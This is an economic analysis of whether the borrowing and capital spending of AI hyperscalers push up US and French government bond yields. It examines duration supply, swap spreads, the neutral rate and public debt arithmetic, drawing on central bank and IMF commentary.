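Ten basis points is a small move by the standards of 2026. The average ten-year yield of the G7 countries rose by more than one percentage point between February and September, according to an IMF analysis described in EconoTimes' *Average G7 10-Year Bond Yield Rises More Than One Percentage Point* (2026). The IMF blamed oil prices, inflation and strained public finances as well as AI investment. Paying one percentage point more on all their debt would eventually cost the United States $323 billion a year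 and France €36 billion. If AI companies are responsible for a tenth of the rise in yields, the 10-basis-point example is about right.

### How the two debts grew

Both governments were on course for more debt well before the AI companies began to borrow heavily. The US government has spent more than it collected in every year since fiscal 2002, and its total debt has doubled since 2016, when it was $19.6 trillion. The pandemic accounts for part of the increase, with a deficit of $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021. But the deficit was still $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, when there was no pandemic or deep recession.

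The latest deficit includes a temporary cost of $145 billion, which the government had to refund to importers after the Supreme Court struck down a large part of President Trump's tariffs. Without the refunds, the deficit would have been about $1.85 trillion, still more than the previous year's $1.78 trillion. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation names an ageing population, health care costs, inadequate revenue and interest as the lasting causes. Interest on debt held by the public rose from $392 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $1.1 trillion in 2026, an increase equal to more than a third of the 2026 deficit.

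In February the CBO projected that debt held by the public would reach $56.2 trillion, or 120 percent of GDP, by 2036. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget now expects worse, because interest rates have risen and tariffs are bringing in less. Congress limits most federal debt to $41.1 trillion. The debt subject to that limit passed $40 trillion on 1 October, and at the previous year's pace of $2.5 trillion, it would reach the limit in about five months. The Treasury can then use accounting measures to delay a default, but the GAO warns that disputes over the limit make Treasuries look less safe.

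French debt was 97.9 percent of GDP in 2019 and jumped during the pandemic. It fell to 109.5 percent in 2023, when inflation and growth raised GDP faster than the debt, and has risen since. The annual deficit widened from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2019 to 5.8 percent in 2024, then narrowed to 5.1 percent, or €152.5 billion, in 2025, according to Insee's *En 2025, le déficit public s’élève à 5,1 % du PIB* (2026). Most of the increase since 2019 comes from spending, which grew by 2.1 points of GDP, while revenue fell by 0.6 points.

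The Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that two "black years" had doubled the savings France needs, from €50 billion to €100 billion, to bring its deficit below the European limit of 3 percent of GDP by the end of the decade. It presumably meant 2023 and 2024, when the deficit grew instead of shrinking as planned. In a report for the government, four independent economists expect a deficit of 6.8 percent of GDP and debt above 130 percent in 2030 if policy doesn't change, according to the fund manager Covéa Finance (2026).

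### France's spread over Germany

Investors usually measure concern about French debt by the spread between French and German ten-year yields. Both countries borrow in euros, and the European Central Bank sets short-term rates for both, so higher euro-area inflation or central bank rates push up both yields and need not change the spread. The spread therefore mainly reflects the extra return that investors want for the risk of lending to France.

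The deficit affects this risk because France has to sell more bonds and investors become less sure that it will ever stabilise its debt. Politics matters because only parliament can pass the spending cuts or tax increases that would stabilise the debt. When President Macron called a snap election in June 2024, the spread widened from about 50 basis points to about 80 within three weeks, although the deficit had hardly changed. The election left no party with a majority, and two prime ministers, Michel Barnier and François Bayrou, later lost office over plans to reduce the deficit.

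By the same arithmetic, an extra 30 basis points adds about €0.9 billion a year to the cost of €310 billion of new bonds, and would add almost €11 billion a year if the increase lasted until France had replaced all its debt. The next test is the presidential election in the spring of 2027. Boursorama's *France* (2026) says the expected record debt puts the country in a very uncomfortable position a few months before the vote.

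The spread also helps to separate French problems from the effects of AI. If AI investment raises interest rates everywhere, French and German yields should rise together. A wider spread suggests French causes, unless investors who used to buy French bonds for the extra return are switching to the hyperscalers' euro bonds. Such switching could happen on a small scale. The €14.5 billion that Amazon raised in Europe in March equals about 5 percent of the French state's bond sales for the year. The spread can also narrow without any fall in French risk, when Germany borrows more and German yields rise.

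### How much they have to sell each year

The US Treasury sold $30.2 trillion of securities at 444 auctions in fiscal 2025. The total is so high because it counts short-term borrowing again each time the Treasury renews it. If the Treasury borrows $1 billion for four weeks and keeps renewing the loan for a year, it sells $13 billion of bills without ever owing more than $1 billion. The OECD must count short-term debt differently, because its figure for the whole world's borrowing in 2026 is only $29 trillion.

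Counting each maturing security once gives a more useful gross figure. In fiscal 2025 the Treasury had to replace $9.1 trillion of maturing debt and borrow $1.9 trillion more. The total was 36 percent of GDP, up from 21 percent in 2014. For fiscal 2026 the GAO expected $9.7 trillion to need replacing, and debt held by the public grew by $2.1 trillion, for a total of about $11.8 trillion.

The French state's €310 billion of bond sales in 2026 is also a gross figure, and it excludes short-term bills. Net borrowing is probably about half that, since the entire public sector's deficit was €152.5 billion in 2025. The debt agency plans to sell €340 billion of bonds in 2027, nearly 10 percent more than in 2026.

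If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised about $270 billion in 2026, they sold the equivalent of 1 percent of all the securities the Treasury auctions in a year, or 2 percent of its borrowing if each maturing security is counted once. But nearly all of that was new debt, so net borrowing is a closer comparison. The $270 billion equals 13 percent of the Treasury's net borrowing and is more than France's whole public sector is likely to have added to its debt in the year.

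The comparison is even closer for very long bonds. The Treasury auctions twenty-year and thirty-year bonds every month, and the average sale in 2025 was about $19 billion, or roughly $450 billion a year in total. Of all Treasuries, these compete most directly with the thirty- and forty-year bonds of companies such as Alphabet. The trillions of dollars of bills that the Treasury sells to money market funds have little bearing on that competition.

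## The case that AI bonds and government bonds compete for the same buyers

An insurer that has promised annuities for the next thirty years loses when interest rates fall, because it earns less on the money it has put aside for them. Thirty-year bonds protect it, since their prices rise when rates fall. Insurers and pension funds therefore accept a fairly low yield on long bonds, but only until their bonds are about as long as their promises, because any more long bonds would add risk.

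The next buyer, perhaps a hedge fund or a general bond fund, has no such promise to match. It can lose a lot on a long bond if rates rise, so it wants a higher yield for taking that risk. The more long bonds there are to sell, the higher the yield has to go.

AI companies could raise governments' borrowing costs in this way even if no pension fund sold a Treasury to buy an Alphabet bond. A thirty-year bond carries much the same interest-rate risk whoever issues it. If Alphabet's bonds paid noticeably more for that risk, investors would move out of Treasuries until Treasury yields rose too.

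Central banks used to buy many government bonds almost regardless of price, but they are now reducing their holdings. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, warn that governments' greater reliance on price-sensitive investors could make yields more volatile. The AI companies also sell many of their bonds at long maturities, where governments have fewer buyers. GlobeSt's *Rising Treasury Yields Reflect Policy Shifts More Than AI Buildout* (2026) reports figures from PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers. The figures appear to mean that by late May the hyperscalers' sales of ten-year bonds for the year equalled 13 percent of the Treasury's, and their sales of thirty-year bonds more than 30 percent.

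### Three ways AI debt adds duration

*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, gives the most detailed account of this mechanism. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published it in February 2026 as its authors' own views. They measure duration in ten-year equivalents, the quantity of ten-year bonds that would carry the same interest-rate risk.

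Long-term company bonds add duration directly. Wall Street forecasts at the time centred on $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds for 2026, which the paper converts into as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents. That is about an eighth of the duration the Treasury adds through its own sales. A plain count of securities puts the share at only 1 or 2 percent because it includes the Treasury's short-term bills, which have almost no duration. The forecast was too low, as hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October. If those bonds were as long on average as the paper assumed, the share would be about 15 percent.

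Private loans add duration through interest-rate swaps. A private credit fund usually lends at a floating rate, which moves with short-term interest rates, but the owner of a data centre would rather know its costs for years ahead. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones, without exchanging the sum used to calculate them.

Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at 6 percentage points above the short-term rate, which is 4 percent. It pays $100 million a year in interest, and would pay $120 million if the short-term rate rose to 6 percent. It then signs a swap with a bank, agreeing to pay a fixed 4.5 percent on $1 billion and receive the short-term rate on the same amount. The bank's payments cover the part of the loan interest that moves with the short-term rate, so the developer pays $105 million a year whether rates rise or fall.

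The bank, or whoever takes over its side of the swap, now receives a fixed rate and pays a floating one. Like an investor who had bought a long bond with short-term borrowing, it would lose money if rates rose. The swap therefore uses up some of the market's capacity to bear interest-rate risk, although nobody has sold a fixed-rate bond.

Market participants told De Vere and colleagues that such swaps may have added $50 billion of ten-year equivalents or more in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with what is known about private credit. The average loan to an AI company runs for 4.7 years, and a swap of that length carries only about half the interest-rate risk of a ten-year bond. Reaching $50 billion would therefore take nearly $100 billion of swaps in three months, when private credit funds had lent AI companies little more than $200 billion in total. Either borrowers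 fixed their rates for much longer than the average loan lasts, or they also swapped loans from other lenders, or the estimate is too high.

The paper's other channel works through banks and other financial companies, which sold about 38 percent of investment-grade bonds in 2025. If hyperscalers displace some of those sales, duration can rise even though the total amount of bonds stays the same. When a bank borrows, the usual chain of transactions is this:

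1. The bank sells a fixed-rate bond to an insurer.
2. The bank prefers to pay a floating rate, so it signs a swap in which a dealer pays it a fixed rate.
3. The dealer needs someone to pay it a fixed rate in turn. It finds an investor who has bought Treasuries with borrowed money and is happy to pass on their fixed interest in return for a floating rate.
4. The investor still owns the Treasuries but no longer bears their interest-rate risk. In effect, the insurer does.

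A hyperscaler that sells the same bond keeps the fixed rate and signs no swap. The insurer now bears the risk of the hyperscaler's bond, and the owner of the Treasuries has to bear their risk or find someone else to take it. The paper calls this displacement "conceivable" and does not estimate its size. The European evidence so far shows companies moving their bond sales to different days to avoid the hyperscalers, but not abandoning those sales.

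### What the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates shows

De Vere and colleagues looked for signs of these channels in market prices. More long-term debt from any source should raise thirty-year yields relative to ten-year yields. The source of that debt should show up in the swap spread, the gap between a Treasury's yield and the fixed rate on a swap of the same length. Treasury yields rise relative to swap rates when the government sells more long bonds, and fall relative to them when data-centre owners rush to fix their rates, because that demand pushes swap rates up.

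| Source of the extra duration | Thirty-year yield relative to ten-year | Treasury yield relative to swap rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury sells more long bonds | Rises | Rises |
| AI borrowers fix their rates with swaps | Rises | Falls |

Many other things move both gaps, so the authors measured how strongly each gap responds to changes in the ten-year term premium. Economists can only estimate that premium, and they used three standard estimates. The gap between ten-year and thirty-year yields had become more sensitive to all three. The thirty-year swap spread had become less sensitive to two of them and slightly more sensitive to the third. The authors describe this divergence as "indicative" of duration from outside the Treasury market.

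This evidence is modest. One of the three estimates is in the wrong direction for the swap spread, and anything else that made banks more eager to own Treasuries than to receive fixed rates in swaps would produce a similar pattern. The paper also came out before nearly all of the AI bond sales of 2026, so the pattern appeared when AI borrowing was still fairly small. The paper doesn't estimate how far yields have risen.

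If the argument about swaps is right, the US government is partly sheltered. Treasury yields rise, but by less than the rates on debt priced from swaps.

### What the IMF and the South African Reserve Bank said

The IMF raised the issue in its Global Financial Stability Report of October 2026, which 后 (2026) describes in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to the article, the IMF attributes the rise in ten-year yields since the start of the Middle East conflict to higher expected short-term rates and a higher term premium. It links the premium most clearly to deficits, government debt and the bonds needed to finance them. It adds that the recent surge in AI-related debt "may" compete with sovereign bonds for investors' demand, as a further source of pressure.

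Some reports stated this more firmly. Randall (2026), in *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*, wrote that according to the IMF, AI debt competes directly with government bonds and adds to Treasury yields, though it does not seem to be the main cause. 凤凰网's *IMF全球金融稳定报告：全球债市或面临“无序”收益率飙升三重压力* (2026) credits a very similar statement to Marc Seidner, an investment chief at PIMCO, so the stronger wording may well be his rather than the IMF's. Vamvakidis and Wu, who summarised the report for the IMF, attribute the rise in yields to energy-driven inflation, fiscal concerns and, in some countries, unexpectedly strong growth, and do not list AI borrowing as a cause.

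The IMF puts the hyperscalers' share of global investment-grade issuance at 10 percent, a figure Randall also cites. This must be a share of company bonds, because governments sell far too many bonds for the figure to include them. It shows that hyperscalers have become important among corporate borrowers, but it is much weaker evidence of how they compare with governments.

The South African Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, issued its warning in its late-November Financial Stability Review. 24/7 Wall St.'s *South Africa's Central Bank Flags AI Borrowing as a Sovereign Yield Risk* (2026) relays a summary from a financial news account on X. According to the summary, the bank warned that hyperscalers increasingly compete with governments for long-term funding and that this could push sovereign yields higher. Like Subacchi, the bank apparently treats the competition as a fact and the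 rise in yields as a possibility. 24/7 Wall St. takes the warning as a sign that AI debt is now large enough to appear in policymakers' models, but the summary mentions no model or estimate.

The same review raised a more immediate worry for South Africans. allAfrica's *Reserve Bank Sounds Alarm As SA Households Burn Through Domestic Savings* (2026) reports that households are running down their savings, and cites the country's low savings rate as a key reason for its low investment. A government whose citizens save little presumably relies more on foreign buyers for its bonds, which would make it more vulnerable if long-term yields rise worldwide.

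### Who buys the AI bonds

Euro-area data support Subacchi's choice of buyers. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the European Central Bank's (ECB's) blog, found that hyperscalers accounted for 15 percent of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. Vaz Cruz (2026), in *Big tech’s growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market*, written for the ECB's November stability review, reports early evidence suggesting that insurers and pension funds hold modestly more hyperscaler debt than its share of the market would imply, which "could, over time, crowd out other issuers".

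Subacchi may have drawn on the blog post, which gives the same estimate of capital spending as she does, but its findings on crowding out are more reassuring than hers. Around the middle of 2026, investors' orders for new hyperscaler bonds began to weaken relative to the amounts on sale, but orders for European companies' bonds stayed strong. Hyperscalers' spreads widened while other companies' spreads remained stable.

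But these spreads are a poor test of the duration argument, because Duquerroy and colleagues measured them against swap rates. If investors had run short of room for long bonds, they would have demanded more yield on all of them, swap rates would have risen too, and the spread might not have changed. Wider hyperscaler spreads suggest that investors are worried about the companies themselves, or about lending too much to a few of them. A shortage of room for duration would raise long government yields, and Duquerroy and colleagues see no such effect in the euro area. They write that in the United States, AI companies' demand for long-term money has "reportedly" contributed to the rise in long-term real (after-inflation) yields.

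Evidence from the euro market can't show whether AI bonds compete with government bonds for buyers in America, because hyperscalers have borrowed too little in euros. They had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, roughly an eighth of what the French state alone planned to sell in 2026. Even if the duration argument were correct, the effect of that borrowing on euro government yields would be hard to detect.

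### How easily investors can switch

An investor who wants long bonds can't always choose freely between Alphabet's and the government's. American companies value their pension promises using yields on highly rated corporate bonds, so for their pension funds, a bond from Alphabet or Microsoft can match those promises more closely than a Treasury. European insurers have a reason to prefer government bonds. Under the standard formula, they must hold capital against the credit risk of company bonds, and more of it for longer ones, but not against that of euro-area government bonds in euros. Most investors also limit what they lend to any one company, but a fund that has reached its limit for Alphabet can still buy Treasuries.

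Many investors can't choose between AI bonds and government bonds. A corporate bond fund that buys Meta's bonds makes room by holding fewer bonds from another company. Money market funds need bills that mature within months, and foreign central banks hold Treasuries as reserves that they can sell quickly in a crisis. AI companies and governments therefore compete directly for pension funds, insurers and general bond funds, which own only part of the government debt.

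Duquerroy and colleagues point out that index-tracking funds may shift towards hyperscalers' bonds automatically as the companies' weight in an index grows. In a corporate index, this takes money from other companies. In a broad index that includes both corporate bonds and Treasuries, such as the Bloomberg US Aggregate, it could also affect Treasuries. But the US government has been adding about eight times as much debt a year as the four biggest AI borrowers, so a fund that tracks such an index will mostly buy more Treasuries.

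Treasuries also have a use that company bonds largely lack. Their owners can borrow cheaply overnight through repo, a short-term loan secured by a bond, because lenders trust that they can sell Treasuries immediately if the borrower defaults. Hedge funds use repo to buy Treasuries while selling Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver such bonds later, and profit from small differences between the two prices. The IMF puts this trade at about $1 trillion. Alphabet's bonds can't replace Treasuries in this trade because they are harder to sell quickly and have no comparable futures market.

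This is a good objection to the idea that AI bonds push Treasuries out of investors' portfolios one for one, but it weakens the duration argument less. A hedge fund that buys a Treasury and sells the matching future supplies the government with cash but passes the interest-rate risk to the future's buyer, often a pension fund or asset manager. That buyer has to fit the duration into its portfolio and may also be considering Alphabet's bonds.

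### What bondholders and central bankers reply

PIMCO answered the duration argument in *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, using data up to 27 May 2026. PIMCO says the duration shock "has not fully arrived", because the average duration of the main American bond indices was still well below its post-pandemic peak. It also calculates that ten-year Treasury yields had risen 51 basis points since late February, and that the term premium accounted for only 13 of them. The duration argument works through the term premium, so on PIMCO's figures AI borrowing could explain at most about a quarter of that rise, and only if deficits had added nothing to the premium.

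The point about average duration is weaker. A bond's duration falls when yields rise, because distant payments lose the most value, so the average can drop even if companies keep selling thirty-year bonds. The average also doesn't measure how many bonds investors have to hold. Twice as many bonds of the same duration would leave it unchanged but double the total interest-rate risk.

By October, after several more very large sales, Seidner was saying that AI debt had become large enough to compete with government bonds for investors' money, though it was still not the main reason for higher yields. BNP Paribas expects hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027 and the net supply of bonds to reach a record $3.7 trillion that year, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Because hyperscalers have little old debt to repay, nearly all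 of their sales would add to the net supply, making up roughly a tenth of it.

In a letter of 6 November replying to two members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) agreed that AI spending and government borrowing together are increasing competition for funding, but said the ECB had found no significant effect on government yields. She added that euro-area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds smoothly and had also increased their holdings of government bonds.

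Investors can hold more of both kinds of bond even if the two compete, because when governments and companies both sell more, investors as a group must hold more of each. Competition would affect the yields they demand. Lagarde's stronger evidence is therefore that yields haven't moved, though for now that evidence comes from a market with few hyperscaler bonds. She calls the effect of future sales uncertain.

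Governments can avoid some of the competition by selling shorter bonds. Both governments and companies are moving to shorter maturities because long-term rates have risen, according to the summary of the OECD's 2026 debt report in interest.co.nz's *Global debt markets are navigating a difficult terrain*. A finance ministry that does this pays less interest now but has to replace its debt more often, at whatever rate then applies. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF is urging governments to lengthen their debt instead.

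### Whether foreign money enlarges the pool

Duquerroy and colleagues ask whether the pool of investors is fixed or can grow to absorb the extra bonds. The hyperscalers' foreign bond sales suggest that they, at least, can find new buyers. Close to 10 percent of their outstanding bonds are in euros, and they have since borrowed in sterling and in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. European households save about €1.4 trillion a year, according to Lagarde, and the hyperscalers' euro bonds total about 3 percent of that.

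Savings on that scale don't translate directly into demand for long bonds, though, because much of the money goes into bank deposits and housing. The companies need people willing to bear the risk of a long bond, such as a loan to Amazon until 2045, and those people are harder to find than people with savings.

Foreign buyers can also ease the pressure in one country while adding to it in another. If a Dutch pension fund buys Amazon's bonds instead of French government bonds, the United States gains a lender at France's expense. Because the world as a whole can't borrow from abroad, its supply of long-term money grows only if people save more or become willing to lend for longer, and they usually want a higher yield to do either.

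## The case that AI investment raises interest rates for every borrower

Alphabet could make borrowing more expensive for the French government even if it paid for all its data centres out of profits. Building them takes electricians, steel, chips and power that other projects would have used, as well as money that Alphabet's shareholders could have lent to someone else. On this view, the pressure on interest rates depends on how much AI companies build, however they pay for it.

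The best-known advocate of this view is Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former second-in-command at the IMF. She has long warned that bond markets are "in a fragile place". She discussed the view on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in *Gita Gopinath on Why Interest Rates Have Surged All Around the World*. Bloomberg's summary lists "the intense capital needs of the AI boom" as one of her three reasons for the pressure on rates, along with demographics and high public debt.

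### Why saving and investment have to balance

People save when they spend less than they earn, which frees workers and materials to build things. The world as a whole can't invest more than it saves, so if companies want to invest more than people want to save, either people have to save more or companies have to scale back their plans.

Suppose the world earns $100 and saves $25, which pays for $25 of houses, factories and equipment. AI companies then want to build an extra $2 of data centres. Planned investment is now $27 but saving is still $25, so interest rates rise. Some households save more, some builders shelve their projects, and saving and investment might both settle at $25.50. The AI companies get their $2, other investment falls by $1.50, and everyone who borrows pays the higher rate, including governments that have nothing to do with AI.

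In *The Third Wave*, a speech at an Atlanta Fed conference in May, Gopinath (2026) described the same mechanism from the saving side. She said global interest rates would go up if China began to save less and nothing else changed. More investment in America should have the same effect. But she pointed out that Chinese investment fell in 2025, after years of trouble in the property market, while the country's saving rate hardly changed. That left more Chinese savings for the rest of the world, and some of the money AI companies need may come from savings that Chinese property developers no longer use.

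The AI boom could push up the short-term rates that central banks set by raising the neutral rate. The neutral rate, which economists write as r-star, is the short-term rate after inflation at which an economy neither overheats nor slackens. If it is 1 percent and the central bank wants 2 percent inflation, a policy rate of 3 percent is neutral. If the AI boom raises the neutral rate to 1.5 percent, a 3 percent policy rate encourages too much spending, and prices rise faster. The bank then has to raise its rate to 3.5 percent just to return to neutral.

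A ten-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over ten years, plus the term premium. A lasting half-point rise in the neutral rate should therefore add about half a point to long yields, even if the term premium doesn't change. PIMCO's figures for the spring of 2026 are compatible with such an effect, since the term premium explained only about a quarter of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields. But oil prices were also pushing up expected interest rates at the time.

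### Why a count of bonds gives the wrong answer

The argument about competition for long-bond buyers depends on how the companies raise their money, while the saving argument depends on what they do with it. A $10 billion data centre illustrates the difference.

| What Alphabet does | Extra saving used | Extra long-term debt for investors to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an additional data centre out of profits | $10 billion | None |
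| Builds an additional data centre with thirty-year bonds | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Sells bonds for a data centre it would have built anyway, and returns the unspent profits to shareholders | None | $10 billion |

In the last case, the shareholders get back as much as the bond buyers put in, and they can lend it again. They may not want to lend it for thirty years, so long-term yields could still rise, but the world has no less saving to lend. Subacchi's observation that hyperscalers have moved from cash to debt is therefore evidence that their bonds compete with other bonds, but it is not by itself evidence that AI uses more of the world's saving.

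Capital spending measures AI companies' demand on the economy better than bond issuance does, because the companies still pay for most of that spending without bonds. On analysts' forecasts, the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending rises by 1.7 percent of American GDP between 2024 and 2026. Some of this increase pays for chips made abroad, so not all of the added demand falls on American workers and materials.

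The boom also reduces saving, because people spend more when their shares rise in value. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, that the S&P 500 rose 80 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, led by technology shares. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, estimates that Americans spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to annual consumption. That is $160 billion to $320 billion, about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised from bonds in 2026.

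### Has total investment gone up?

McKay also notes that American private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this view. The share going to data centres and computers has risen, while the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen. If total investment hasn't risen relative to GDP, it is hard to see why AI investment would have raised interest rates.

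One answer is that housing shrank because rates rose. When saving responds little to interest rates, a surge of investment in one industry pushes rates up until other investment has fallen by nearly as much, so total investment hardly changes. Long-term rates did rise. Robertson reported for Reuters on 14 August that the inflation-adjusted thirty-year American yield was around 3 percent, close to an 18-year high, and that inflation-adjusted ten-year yields in Germany and Britain were at about their highest in more than a decade.

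Housing may instead have already been weak for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. In that case, AI companies took up labour and savings that home builders were no longer using, and put little upward pressure on interest rates. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, interprets the American saving and investment figures this way and blames the budget deficit. A deficit is negative saving, so it can raise rates without any rise in investment.

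The flat total fits both answers. Choosing between them would require knowing how many houses Americans would have built without the AI boom. Horwich thinks that AI is heating the economy moderately, and that a housing recovery on top of current data-centre spending would put much more pressure on rates.

### What central bankers and economists say about the neutral rate

Estimates of the American neutral rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. Before the bond sales of 2026, economists were already asking whether AI would keep the rate high. In December, Brookings (2025) published a discussion of Lukasz Rachel's paper *What Next for r\**, which weighs the saving of ageing households against the capital that AI and government deficits might need. According to investingLive, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook raised the same question in February 2026,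 pointing to the surge in spending on data centres and chips.

By October, several central bankers were linking AI investment to higher interest rates. Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank called it one of the key factors behind the higher cost of money, according to a Reuters report from the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, relayed by 凤凰网. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, said that the neutral rate was already higher but that he couldn't tell by how much. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, expected rates to be a little higher on average. The Bank of Japan gave AI-related demand as one reason for a recent rate increase.

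When President Trump nominated him in January, Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, was arguing that AI would raise productivity so much that the Fed could cut rates without causing inflation, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. He later said in Bangkok that central banks should treat AI investment as a shock that plainly raises demand before it raises supply. The two positions are compatible if the extra supply comes later, but they imply different interest rates in the meantime. His vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that AI investment was adding to American demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

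Academic economists expected AI to have a smaller effect, at least early in the year. The University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 of them, and almost 60 percent thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by a negligible amount, less than 0.2 percentage points, over two years.

In the most direct test so far, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about AI did not explain the rise in the neutral rate. They reasoned that if hopes for AI had raised the rate, market-based estimates of it should have risen when such news came out, so they looked at market movements around those times. News about government debt and monetary policy did not explain the rise either, so the paper also doesn't support blaming deficits.

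A study of this kind is good at measuring the effect of surprises but poor at detecting effects that build up slowly. Investors learned about the data centres over three years, from quarterly reports, planning applications and electricity contracts, so no single day would show much of an effect. The one-point rise also goes back to 2020, well before AI spending was large enough to matter. The paper is good evidence that AI was not the main cause of the whole rise, but weaker evidence about AI's effect in 2026.

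PIMCO has argued that AI could even lower the neutral rate. In a July article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the firm drew on research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models. PIMCO suggests this is because people who fear for their jobs save more, and because investors expect a more productive economy to generate more tax revenue, which makes government debt safer.

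There is little sign of the extra saving. Horwich reports that the American saving rate has generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention and is near historic lows. The market reaction to a new model also reflects expectations about AI's eventual effect on incomes and jobs more than the money needed to build data centres this year. Yields could therefore fall on the day of a release and still rise over the year as construction goes ahead.

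### When growth pays for the higher rate

A government can afford a higher interest rate if its economy also grows faster. The usual way to work this out is the debt equation:

**change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × d + p**

Here *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the average interest rate on that debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP, and *p* is the deficit before interest, also as a share of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, while growth reduces it relative to GDP. Both *r* and *g* have to include inflation, or both exclude it.

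A government with debt of 100 percent of GDP, no deficit before interest, and interest and growth rates of 4 percent has a stable debt ratio. If the AI boom raised its interest rate by half a point and growth stayed the same, the ratio would start to rise.

| Extra growth | Change in r − g | Effect on the debt ratio each year | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 points | +0.5 points | 104.9% |
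| 0.5 points | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 point | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | 95.3% |

Without extra growth, the government could also hold its debt ratio steady by raising taxes or cutting spending by half a percent of GDP every year for as long as the higher rate lasts.

The effect on a government's debt ratio also depends on when the growth arrives. The *r* in the equation is the average rate on all the debt, so it rises slowly, while extra growth immediately reduces the whole ratio. If higher yields and faster growth arrived together, a government would be better off for several years. But if it paid the full extra half point for five years before any extra growth came, its debt ratio would rise by about 2.4 points, and an extra half point of growth after that would stop the rise without reversing it.

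Growth should also shrink *p*. PIMCO cites researchers at Stanford and the London Business School who argue that American tax revenue responds strongly to long-run productivity, and spending much less. If a government spends 20 percent of GDP before interest and the economy is 1 percent larger than expected, the same spending is 19.8 percent of GDP. PIMCO concedes that this leaves out any increase in transfers such as pensions, which voters might well demand in a richer country.

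Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has a more basic objection, which Sumner discusses on his blog. Faster growth brings in more tax, but it can also raise the interest rate, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now and companies have more reason to invest. In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate equals a constant plus a multiple of consumption growth, and economists often set that multiple between 1 and 2. If it is 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by one point, and *r* − *g* doesn't change. If it is 2, the interest rate rises by two points, and a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP ends up worse off by 1 percent of GDP a year once it has refinanced its old debt.

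Cristina Arellano, another Minneapolis Fed economist, gives a reason to expect a smaller rise. The model depends on growth in consumption, and technology accounts for about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption. Growth largely in data centres should therefore raise the neutral rate by less than growth in things households buy.

### Whether the growth is coming

AI already supports growth because building data centres counts towards GDP. Gopinath credits it with offsetting the damage from tariffs, which the IMF estimates at about 0.7 percentage points of world growth over 2025 and 2026. That support lasts only while the spending keeps rising. For AI to help keep government debt manageable over decades, it has to make the rest of the economy more productive.

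Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Chicago Fed, is among the optimists about productivity in *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026* (2026). He had argued a year and a half earlier that American productivity growth had picked up, that technology and AI looked like the cause, and that the improvement might last several years. Others put the increase down to one-off changes after the pandemic, such as working from home.

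Horwich's figures are less encouraging. Even in information services and software, where companies adopted AI first, output per worker jumped in 2023 and then fell for four quarters. Its rise through 2025 was within the normal range of the past 20 years. The information sector is also only about 6 percent of GDP, so it would have to grow almost 17 percentage points a year faster to add one point to GDP growth. Most of any boom therefore has to come from other industries.

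AI has not yet produced a productivity boom, according to three economy-wide measures that run to early 2026. The most refined measure, from the San Francisco Fed, corrects for how hard firms are using their workers and machines, and it has drifted down since 2024. A few hints of gains have appeared in particular industries. For example, European research found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI.

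Productivity figures are usually weak in the early years of a big technology. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and measured productivity often falls at first because firms spend time and money on retraining and reorganising before they see a return. McKay describes the present stage as "building the machine". The data also end in early 2026, and the models that companies use have become far more capable since. Weak figures so far don't rule out a boom, but a boom that arrives in 2035 wouldn't help a finance ministry pay higher interest rates today.

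Even a real gain might be temporary. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, distinguishes a one-time rise in what the economy can produce from a lasting acceleration. If AI made an economy 5 percent larger and growth then returned to normal, a debt ratio of 100 percent would drop to about 95 percent and go no lower. If the government had counted on faster growth every year, the ratio would soon climb back to where it was.

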